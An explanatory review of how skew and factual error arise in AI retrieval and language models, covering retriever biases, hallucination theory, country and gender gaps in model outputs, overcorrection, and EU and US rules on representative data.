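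There may also be good reasons to choose English passages. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that about 73% of the passages known to answer these MKQA questions are in English Wikipedia. None of the six other languages they list has more than 1.4%. Even a retriever with no language preference would have to return many English passages to do well on this test.

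Park and colleagues used a regression to predict each retriever's preference for a language from the amount of text, the location of the answers and similar factors. They treated whatever the regression couldn't predict as the retriever's own preference. Much of the apparent preference for English then disappeared, and they conclude that retrievers mainly favour passages in the language of the question. Their figures only partly support this, because the question's own language came first for four of eight languages, but English still came first for French, Italian and Spanish questions.

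Translating the question into English before searching often helps on this test. With one large model, it raised the score for Thai questions from 40.7 to 60.5, though it lowered the score for German ones. The test's questions came from English speakers, so the gain may not carry over to questions Thai speakers ask about Thailand. For example, an English query about a Thai tax form could miss the only page with the answer.

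### Why retrievers come to prefer machine-written text

Retrievers can also favour passages that a language model wrote. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contain human-written passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. The five retrievers trained on passages that people had marked as relevant to a question favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though not always significantly. The other eight showed no consistent preference.

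Training three of the other retrievers on MS MARCO, a standard collection of questions and marked passages, also moved them towards machine-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reports the same shift in a retriever called Contriever. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever's first result for questions about scientific claims was the right human-written passage 27.7% of the time and the right machine-written one 22.7% of the time. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

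Huang and colleagues trace this to the training data. The passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, and machine-written text tends to be more fluent too. A retriever trained on this data can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and will then also give machine-written passages higher scores.

Fluency itself may not be the main cue. One measure of fluency is how easily a language model can predict the text. In Huang and colleagues' own data, this measure had a correlation of only about −0.02 to −0.03 with retrievers' scores. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retrievers' own networks and found that it matched relevance little better than chance. The marked passages and the machine-written ones probably share other features that neither study identified.

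Two repairs reduce the preference for machine-written passages. The first replaces the wrong answers that a retriever trains on with passages that people marked as relevant to other questions. These are about as fluent as the right answers, so fluency no longer helps the retriever tell them apart. This moved the average from −0.097 to −0.023 on a scale from −1 (only machine-written passages in the top five) to +1 (only human-written ones), but it also made the retriever less accurate.

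The second repair needs no retraining. Let n be the average direction from human-written to machine-written embeddings, scaled to length 1. Each passage's embedding v is replaced by

v′ = v − (v · n) n

which removes the part of v that lies along that direction. In tests on five datasets, this left between 10% and 67% of the original preference, depending on the retriever.

In these tests, choosing the machine-written version does not add a factual error, because both versions have nearly the same content. On the open web, competing pages differ in content, so a fluent machine-written summary about bus strikes in general could displace a driver's clumsy account of the strike in Lima.

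### Wording that hints at who is asking

The way people phrase a question can also change what a search returns. For *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories, with one question in each pair worded as a left-leaning person might ask it and the other as a right-leaning person might. They used these to search about 17,000 articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right. All six retrieval methods they tested returned more articles that matched the asker's politics, and 2,552 real questions from Reddit gave a similar result.

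The effect was small. They measured the lean of the top ten results as

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

and the two versions of a question differed by between 0.023 and 0.045. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the difference amounts to one swapped article in every four to nine searches. Some of it may be the retriever doing its job. One question asks whether a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty, and its partner asks whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. An article about job losses is a better answer to the second.

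Poorer results for a dialect are harder to defend. Tang and colleagues took 4,999 health questions in mainstream English and used software to add features of African American English. They then tested how well each retrieval method found the original doctor's reply among 112,165 replies. A method scored 1 if it ranked that reply first, ½ if second and 0.1 if tenth. The average score fell by 0.023 to 0.051 when the questions were in the dialect.

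The software produced phrases such as "how might can that renal functions be monitored", which few people would write, so the measured drop is probably too large. Real questions with features of the dialect also scored lower than real questions in mainstream English, significantly so for five of the six methods, but the two sets came from different patients with different complaints. Translating the dialect questions into mainstream English before searching didn't close the gap, and helped only the weaker retrievers.

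### Does looking things up fill the gaps?

The best evidence that search can fill a gap comes from Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025). *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* tested a small Gemini model on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in ten countries, with and without Google search. Search raised the model's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. One question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team. The model chose Real Madrid without search. With search, it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club.

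The researchers' own collection of cultural facts helped much less, and the best score with it on the Ethiopian questions was 62.9%. The collection didn't mention the club, and 19% to 25% of the entries in two of its four sources were about the United States. The web is also skewed towards Western countries, but it is much larger and so more likely to contain the fact.

Search also made the model's answers more stereotyped. In another test, each question describes a person, for example as "a fighter", and asks which of four nationalities the person has. The model can also answer that it is unsure, which is the only answer counted as correct. Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it. Both results make sense if search mainly supplies what people have written. A web page can contain the answer to a question about a football club, but nobody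 can tell a stranger's nationality from a description like that, so the pages a search finds can only mislead.

Search didn't make longer writing more convincing either. Nine people from each of the ten countries rated stories set in their country, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between stories written with and without search. The result may understate what search can do, because the model sometimes summarised web pages instead of telling a story, and the raters marked those responses down. The study tested only small models that are now old, and only in English.

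More recent evidence is also mixed. In their 2026 test of local facts in 11 languages, Chen and colleagues found that retrieval gave limited and uneven gains. Poulenard and colleagues are testing knowledge graphs as another approach for Latin America. These graphs store facts as links between people, places and things, and give developers more control over what a model receives. The team builds the graphs from Wikipedia articles, so a custom that no article describes would still be missing.

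## True statements, skewed answers: the debate since 2024

Bias and factual error are different faults, but the same gap in the data can cause both. If no web page describes a local custom, for example, it will be missing from a chatbot's list of local customs, which skews the list. If a user asks about that custom directly, the chatbot may invent a description, which is a factual error.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained on perfectly accurate text will still state some falsehoods after pretraining, under conditions that ordinary pretraining tends to meet. One of their examples is Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. They told DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in July, June and January.

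### Facts that appear only once

The most relevant part of the proof concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from some words and apply them to others, but it can't infer Kalai's birthday from other people's. If the training text usually gives a date when discussing a birthday, a model that imitates the text will also give a date for a person whose birthday it has never seen, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

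To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species. The next bird then has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only ones about that person, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

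error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of examples. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probability a model gives to its more likely answers and how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements about people in country A and 10 million about people in country B, all of them true. In A, 10% of the statements are the only one about that person, while in B 60% are. If the model is well calibrated for both countries, its lowest possible error rates are roughly:

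A: 10% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 8%

B: 60% − 0.5% − 4.2% = 55%

The model produces far more false statements about people in B, although the text contains none. These figures assume that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. If users in B ask mostly about people who seldom appear in the text, the error rate will be higher.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link on a small scale by training simple models on 5,000 statements drawn from 20,000 facts about films and varying how often facts repeated. The more facts appeared only once, the more falsehoods the models produced. Repeating some training examples reduced the falsehoods by making the models less calibrated, so Miao and Kearns suggest that developers reconsider removing duplicates so aggressively. The choice of facts to repeat would matter, since repeating only facts about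 country A would do little for country B. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, this way of estimating falsehoods works only if the language model is sufficiently well calibrated.

 That 2026 paper also attributes such falsehoods mainly to the many facts that are rare in the training data.

The theorem doesn't make falsehoods inevitable in a finished chatbot, because a model can answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that doesn't. They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling models that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only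 if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Refusing to guess can replace errors with a skew. If the model declines every question about a birthday it hasn't seen, it will make few false statements about either country, but it will leave far more people asking about B without an answer. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a related trade-off between how often a system produces falsehoods and how much of the range of valid statements it covers. It points out that a system can keep its rate of falsehoods low by repeating true statements more often than false ones. A system can therefore have a low error rate and still cover very little of that range.

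### Error rates by country

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's accuracy depends on the country a question is about. Speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about official population and health statistics, such as fertility rates. The researchers asked eight models these questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in five languages. The table gives the average share of correct answers for two of the languages.

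| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) got 66% to 79% of the British and American questions right, but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. Letting the models answer Yorùbá questions about Nigeria in English raised the average score by 1.9 points, so difficulty in writing Yorùbá explains little of the problem.

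Afolabi and colleagues doubt that the amount of text online explains the gap, because the United States has far more than the United Kingdom and the models did equally well on both. They suspect the format matters, since Nigeria's public figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mostly on prose. British and American figures also come from tables, but journalists presumably quote them more often. If so, the Nigerian figures resemble birthdays that appear only once in training data, though the study didn't count how often each figure appears there. A shortage of text could also still matter for Nigeria, because the study's comparison covers only two heavily documented countries.

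The gap appears only for some kinds of fact. In a separate test in English, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of questions about culture in the 54 African countries and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. A test limited to capitals and presidents would have made the model look reliable on Africa.

The Nigerian scores don't show how many answers were false, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Timing may also explain part of the gap. The correct answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from a 2024 survey whose final report came out in 2025, perhaps too late for some models' training data. The researchers reply that the models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions are about that census.

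Other tests mostly find gaps in the same direction. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares GPT-5's estimates with survey answers in 90 societies and finds an average correlation of 0.89 in the West and 0.78 in Africa. *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, reports the weakest results on African and Asian content, though 78% of its items are North American. *BRoverbs* (2025) summarises an earlier test, WorldBench, in which models made more errors about lower-income countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), models made fewer unsupported statements in English and German than in Danish and Icelandic, though the detection software may raise more false alarms in the smaller languages.

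Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, found the reverse. Four open models gave figures within 10% of the true value for 35.1% of questions about Africa and 24.4% of those about Europe. The models almost never declined to answer, and 71.8% of their responses were wrong figures. Hung attributes the higher score for Africa partly to the 10% threshold and the choice of indicators. One indicator was the number of AI laws a country had passed, and a model that always guessed zero would be right about many countries. How well a region appears to be served therefore depends partly on which facts a test includes.

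### Correct beliefs, lopsided stories

A fact-checker can find an error in a fertility rate but not in the gender of an invented character. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to questions about gender with the characters the models wrote. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight models the same questions and, using prompts that didn't mention gender, had them write scripts and other media about a person doing each task.

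When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that roughly matched the surveys, with an average correlation of 0.81. Their answers implied that men made up 44% of the people doing these tasks, but 66% of the main characters in their stories were male. For cooks, the male share was 16% in the answers and 79% in the stories. The percentages are approximate because the researchers had to convert answers such as "most often done by men" into numbers. The American sample also included only 30 people.

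Tuning can turn a majority view into a near-unanimous one, but that would not explain the result for cooks, because a model that exaggerated its stated view of cooks would write almost entirely about women. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that films and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men, probably influenced the models through their training data. One Kenyan model fits this explanation. Its developers had tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only model whose stories had a larger share of women than its direct answers implied.

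The skew also depended on the language of the prompt, so testing these models only in English would have missed much of the problem. For India and Nigeria, the shift towards men was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yorùbá as in English. For Kenya, it was about twice as large in Swahili as in English. There was no shift in Hausa.

### Advice without religion

Wingate and colleagues built the AllFaith benchmark to test 27 models for bias by omission, using questions on subjects such as marriage, addiction and honesty. On average, only about 8% of answers mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, well below what Americans in the accompanying survey expected.

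This gap is larger than is typical even of the questions the researchers collected, because they started with 343 and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between the survey and the models. Each question had only about 33 ratings, so this selection also favoured questions whose ratings were high by chance. If half of all Americans would expect religion in an answer, a sample of 33 would typically miss that figure by about 9 percentage points.

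The survey also sets a weaker standard than the term "expectation" suggests. People's average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, meaning that an answer would "maybe" refer to religion. The questions were also about a conversation between two ordinary people, and people may want something different from a chatbot.

The scoring has problems too. The paper presents GPT-5.4's advice to someone who regrets past mistakes as an example of an answer without religion, but the advice includes talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also lists grief both among the subjects where models mentioned religion most and among those where they mentioned it least. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that models seldom bring up religion in response to these questions. It doesn't show which subjects are worst affected or how large the gap is in ordinary use.

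### Slanted selections of true facts

Omissions are easier to identify when a model has been given the missing material. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* introduces PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions about American politics. Each comes with three articles on the same story, from outlets rated left, centre and right. The researchers had a model answer each question from one article at a time, and split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. Roughly 47,000 were shared between sides. Of those that came from one side only, 19,200 were neutral and 5,200 were slanted, meaning their selection or emphasis could sway a reader.

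Five models then answered each question from all three articles together, as a RAG system would after fetching them. The models did not filter out slanted material. Even Llama 2, whose answers had the lowest density of slanted facts, reproduced 55% to 60% of the slanted facts from each side, compared with slightly less than half of the shared and neutral facts.

Newer models did no better than older ones. On a sample of 500 questions, slanted facts made up 7.9% to 12.0% of the answers of eight open models released from 2023 to 2025. The share was 10.0% for both Qwen3-8B and the older Qwen2-7B, and it was higher for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems. The study doesn't show that models favour one party, because no individual model's gap between right-leaning and centrist facts was statistically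 significant. "Centre" is only a position relative to other outlets and doesn't mean neutral.

People often disagree about which facts are slanted. Five judges assessed 594 facts and reached an agreement of 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this means two judges agree about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed at random. Software labelled the rest, and it matched the judges' combined verdicts about as well as the judges matched each other. The labels are good enough to compare systems, but not to settle whether a particular fact is slanted.

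Most attempts to remove the slant also removed other facts. Training Llama 2 to prefer less slanted answers cut the slanted share from 7.9% to 2.6%, but it also cut coverage of the shared and neutral facts from 45% to 23%. The paper concludes that the methods worked largely by shortening answers. Its figures don't completely fit this explanation, because the trained model reproduced a slightly larger share of each side's slanted facts than before. If a shorter answer contains as many slanted facts, they should make up more of it. It is therefore unclear how much slanted material the training removed. Simply instructing Llama 2 to be neutral reduced coverage by only 1 point, but it lowered the slanted share by just 1.2 points.

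### When a correction causes errors

In February 2024 users found that the image generator in Gemini, Google's chatbot, produced pictures of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being told to. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *FACT-OR-FAIR* that Google suspended the service after wide press coverage. They treat the episode as a sign that promoting diversity isn't always appropriate. A generic doctor has no correct race or gender, so varying them across many pictures can offset a skew, but the same correction produces historical errors in pictures of German soldiers of 1943.

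Corrections can overshoot in fiction too. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced representation of men and women, all but one of the models they tested overshot towards women. In GPT-5.1's stories, the correlation with the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22, so the model was more likely to write about women in the roles that local people associated with men. Asking for the actual demographics of each role avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably improve the match.

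Huang and colleagues proved that accuracy and evenness conflict when a model answers a question that has one right answer. Suppose there are k options and the model picks the right one a share a of the time. They measure evenness by entropy, scaled so that 1 means the model picks all options equally often and 0 means it always picks the same one. The most even way to distribute the wrong answers is to split them equally among the other k − 1 options, which gives

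maximum evenness = −[a × log(a) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log(k)

With two options and 90% accuracy, this is 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47.

| Accuracy | Maximum evenness, two options | Maximum evenness, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

This limit applies only when both scores come from the same questions. Huang and colleagues also asked factual questions, such as whether men or women have the higher employment rate in the United States, and separate open questions about individuals, such as which of four people described was least likely to have shoplifted. On gender, GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the factual questions correctly and had an evenness of 0.97 on the open ones. If both scores had come from the same questions, evenness could not have exceeded 0.26. A model can therefore be accurate about groups without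 applying group averages to individuals.

The trade-off between accuracy and variety doesn't explain all of a model's errors either. On factual questions about race, GPT-4o was right only 54.6% of the time, even though its evenness was just 0.04, meaning it nearly always repeated the same answer, right or wrong.

Scoring the two kinds of question separately doesn't help a model tell them apart. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" has a historical answer, and a request for "a soldier" leaves the choice open, but "a typical soldier" could be read either way. Context can also make the two kinds harder to distinguish. When the researchers added real group statistics to the open questions about gender, GPT-4o's evenness fell to 0.84, and 64% of its choices matched the statistics.

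Evenness is also a questionable measure of fairness for some of the open questions. If a security guard asks which shopper is a thief and gives no evidence, a model that picks at random accuses everyone equally often. Declining to pick anyone would be better, but it wouldn't score higher on evenness.

### Which world should the answers match?

A finding of skew depends on the reference. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about farmers in some country, and 30 of the farmers are women. With made-up figures for each reference, the same stories get four different verdicts:

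| Reference | Women per 100 farmers | Verdict on the stories |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it is, from a census | 40 | 10 too few |
| Users' expectations, from a survey | 25 | 5 too many |
| Equal coverage of men and women | 50 | 20 too few |
| A fairer world, chosen to offset decades of male farmers in films | 60 | 30 too few |

The argument for using the actual world as the reference is that evidence can settle disputes about it. For factual questions there is little reason to use any other reference, since a wrong fertility rate for Nigeria is no better if users expected it. But measuring the world also involves choices. Across 12 occupations in India, the survey by Kazemi and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.42 with official labour statistics, compared with 0.89 for the five formal jobs, such as doctor and teacher. They attribute the difference to official surveys that undercount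 women in informal work. If they are right, a developer who matched the official figures would copy the undercount.

Users' expectations make more sense as a reference for advice, because good advice depends on who receives it. Wingate and colleagues chose this reference to avoid judging models by their own ideal. But more religious respondents to their survey expected more religion in answers, so an average may suit neither believers nor non-believers. Expectations can be a poor guide to factual answers. By the paper's measure, 65% of respondents thought an answer to "How old is the universe?" might refer to religion. GPT-5.4 replied that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and Wingate and colleagues count this as an omission. Adding creation stories wouldn't make the figure false, but some readers might take them for rival estimates.

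For personal questions, Wingate and colleagues suggest mentioning religious support as one option, or asking whether the user wants it. This lets each person set the standard for their own answer, rather than applying an average to everyone. It also avoids guessing someone's religion from how they write.

Equal coverage is attractive for political disputes because the developer doesn't have to decide who is right, but someone still has to decide what the sides are. One article each from the left, centre and right may suit American party politics, but not a dispute over water between farmers and a city. Giving a false claim the same space as a true one would also mislead readers. Equal coverage of countries would give Iceland as many examples as India, and therefore many more per person.

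People who favour a fairer world as the reference argue that stories influence what their audiences think is possible, so matching today's patterns could help to preserve them. Kazemi and colleagues argue that a model that follows a local survey repeats patterns that people there may be trying to change, while a model that aims for balance imposes its developers' values on them. They leave the decision to policymakers, the communities affected and the organisations that deploy models. Those communities may disagree among themselves. People can also mistake a picture of how the world should be for a picture of how it is. Danks and London require developers to disclose deliberate departures from the facts, which would make that mistake less likely.

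These positions conflict less if each applies to a different task, so that factual answers match the world, advice suits the person asking, and summaries of disputes cover the range of serious views. But some requests involve more than one of these tasks. A teacher who asks for a picture of a typical Indian engineer for a school poster may want an accurate picture of the profession, or may want girls in the class to see themselves in it. The teacher hasn't said which, so the model would have to ask or explain its choice.

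## Rules on representative data since 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that would have required the data used to develop risky systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody could have complied in full, because large datasets always contain some errors and none matches a population in every respect. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is more lenient. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data must be "sufficiently representative", and free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

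### Separate tests for skew and error

Article 10 treats skewed data and errors in the data as different faults. A scan labelled healthy when the patient had cancer is an error. A million correctly labelled scans from one country could be free of errors and still not be representative. The requirement that data be "complete" is harder to classify, since a dataset that lacks a group of patients is both incomplete and unrepresentative. A separate article covers the accuracy of the finished system. The Commission's summary of the rules omits the qualifications "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" and says that data must be representative and free of errors, though it notes that it isn't legally binding.

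Whether data are "representative" depends on the system's intended purpose, which its developer states. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant for, and must take account of the place and setting where the system will be used. Developers also have to look for biases, but only those that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

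Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to state what their data are supposed to measure. This would have helped with the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used medical costs to measure patients' need for care. The company would have had to state that assumption, and a reviewer could have questioned it.

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 10 doesn't cover a general chatbot that writes mostly about men, unless someone supplies it for one of the high-risk uses.

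### Later dates, and a dispute over medical devices

Article 10's duties don't apply to anyone yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A key reason for the delay, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), is that many of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply didn't exist.

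Medical devices may never come fully under Article 10. The AI Omnibus left them subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device laws. But the Commission has also proposed a reform of the device laws under which, Osborne Clarke explains, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical devices directly. The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

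When members of the Parliament backed a similar change in early 2026, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful duties attached to it. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) accepts that the AI Act addresses training data and bias more explicitly than device law, but argues that targeted guidance under device law could handle many of the same concerns. Such guidance could be more specific than Article 10 because it would cover only medicine, but manufacturers could ignore it more easily unless the reform makes it binding.

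### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Checking whether a system makes more mistakes for one ethnic group requires data on people's ethnicity. EU privacy law generally forbids organisations to process such data, with some exceptions. The AI Omnibus widened one of these exceptions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. The developer of a high-risk system may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The developer must secure the records, limit their reuse, keep them from other parties and document why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

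The earlier version covered only developers of high-risk systems. The law now also covers organisations that use those systems, and the developers and users of other AI, under the same conditions if a bias could cause serious harm or illegal discrimination. It allows them to test for bias but doesn't require it.

### American guidance and purchasing rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 10. The closest is the voluntary guidance by Schwartz and colleagues, which divides bias into systemic, statistical and human types. Their statistical category mixes skew with error, because its causes include both unrepresentative samples and "wrong data". They distinguish the two more clearly when discussing harm, writing that "AI technologies can be perfectly accurate and still contribute to harmful outcomes."

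In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. The principles aren't binding and set no minimum numbers.

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

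The first principle covers factual error, and the second covers some kinds of skew. Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A partisan lean that a model picks up unintentionally from web text seems to fall outside that ban. Neither principle addresses whether the training data represent the people a model serves.

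The order's definition of DEI also mixes factual error with bias. It includes both distorting facts about race or sex and manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output. A varied set of pictures of doctors is not a historical error, as a picture of a Black Viking may be, and the order gives no reference for judging whether the set is skewed.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the memo that implements the order, tells agencies to request four things from vendors: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matched political questions, but don't have to. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

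Agencies differ on how much of the order to put in contracts. In late September 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause, effective 19 October, that requires "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause dropped the draft's ban on partisan judgements, although the government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

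### A hospital buys a system trained abroad

Suppose a Portuguese hospital buys a new system in late 2028 that checks chest X-rays for lung cancer. A South Korean company trained it on scans from specialist hospitals in Seoul and sells it for use on adults in hospitals across the EU. If Article 10 applies to medical devices by then, the company has to show that its data suit that purpose. The target population is all adults who have chest X-rays in EU hospitals, a much larger group than this one hospital's patients.

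| Subject | What the company should document | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Which hospitals and years the scans come from, and why doctors took them | Whether specialist referrals are standing in for ordinary patients |
| Labels | Who decided that a scan showed cancer, and on what evidence | A sample of labels against later biopsies |
| People | Patients' age, sex and other relevant traits | Error rates by group, and each group's share compared with European patients |
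| Setting | Differences in scanners, other lung diseases and referral habits | Results of tests in European hospitals |
| Gaps | Groups with too few cases, and plans to add more | Whether the company filled the gaps or warned buyers about them |

Only the second row is mainly about errors in the data. The setting can matter even if the system reads scans equally well everywhere. Suppose it catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of patients without cancer. In the Seoul hospitals, 200 of every 1,000 patients scanned have cancer, compared with 20 of every 1,000 in the Portuguese hospital.

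share of flags that are right = cancers caught / (cancers caught + false alarms)

Seoul: 180 / (180 + 40) = 82%

Portugal: 18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

Every Korean record could be correct, but a Portuguese doctor who relied on the Korean figure would trust the system's warnings far too much.

The hospital may also want to know whether the system works for an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of its patients. To measure a 90% detection rate to within 6 percentage points, it needs about 96 cancer patients from that group. At a cancer rate of 2%, it would need scans from about 4,800 people in the group, or about 48,000 patients in all. A single hospital might need years of records, so it would make sense for several to combine their results. Article 4a's exception doesn't allow them to pass the sensitive records to each other or to the company, but they could share totals that identify nobody.

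The hospital has few duties of its own here. As far as it controls the scans it feeds into the system, it must make sure they suit the system's purpose. Schwartz and colleagues recommend that the organisation using a system test it for bias in its own setting, which Article 4a permits but does not require.

A regulator could easily show that the company had no European test results or had never examined its data for bias. It would have a harder time proving that a dataset with some European patients was not "sufficiently" representative. The company could also narrow the system's stated purpose, for example by excluding patients with scarring from tuberculosis. That would make its claims more accurate, but those patients would lose any benefit from the system.

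### Vague limits, missing records and consent

A fixed number would be easier to enforce than "sufficiently representative", and American hiring guidelines have one. Schwartz and colleagues explain that federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If software shortlists 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76, which is below the limit. This rule applies to outcomes, and a similar rule for the make-up of data would be hard to justify. A 5% share of the data might be plenty for one task and far too little for another, and a small group sometimes needs a larger share of the data than it has of the population. A limit on the difference in error rates between groups would be more relevant, provided there are enough cases to measure it.

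The records needed to measure such a difference often don't exist. Many European hospitals don't record ethnicity, and Schwartz and colleagues note that data may be missing more often for marginalised groups. A hospital could ask patients to volunteer the information, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and reweighting can't fully correct for that. Leaving ethnicity out of a system doesn't prevent bias, because a model can infer it from other details, such as a postcode.

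Privacy is a reason not to collect more data. The IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that a developer who needs ethnicity data to make a system fair may still fail after getting them. This is a good argument for strict limits on the data, but not for skipping the bias test. Even if the developer can't fix the system, a hospital that knows which patients it works poorly for can avoid using it for them. The duty to delete the data also has a drawback, since a developer that updates its system may have to collect them again to repeat the test.

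Following two sets of rules also costs manufacturers money. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, an industry body, reports that medical devices remain under both the AI Act and device law. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's proposal to change device law aims partly to make the rules more cost-effective. Removing duplicate paperwork would save money without harming patients. Testing on more kinds of patient is expensive under either law, but if the company doesn't pay for it, diagnoses may be missed.

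Some communities don't want to be in the data. Schwartz and colleagues list Indigenous peoples among the groups that datasets consistently under-represent, and say that reusing data for new purposes raises questions of consent. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to account for the original purpose of any personal data, so a regulator could notice such reuse. But European privacy law gives rights mainly to individuals, and genetic data that some members of a community agree to share can reveal facts about relatives and neighbours who refused.

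Communities can hold the data themselves, though this takes money and skills that many lack. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings it still controls. If a community refuses to share its data, a developer can respect that decision and tell buyers that nobody has tested the system on that group. The dataset will then be less representative, and the system may work less well for people who never took part in the decision.
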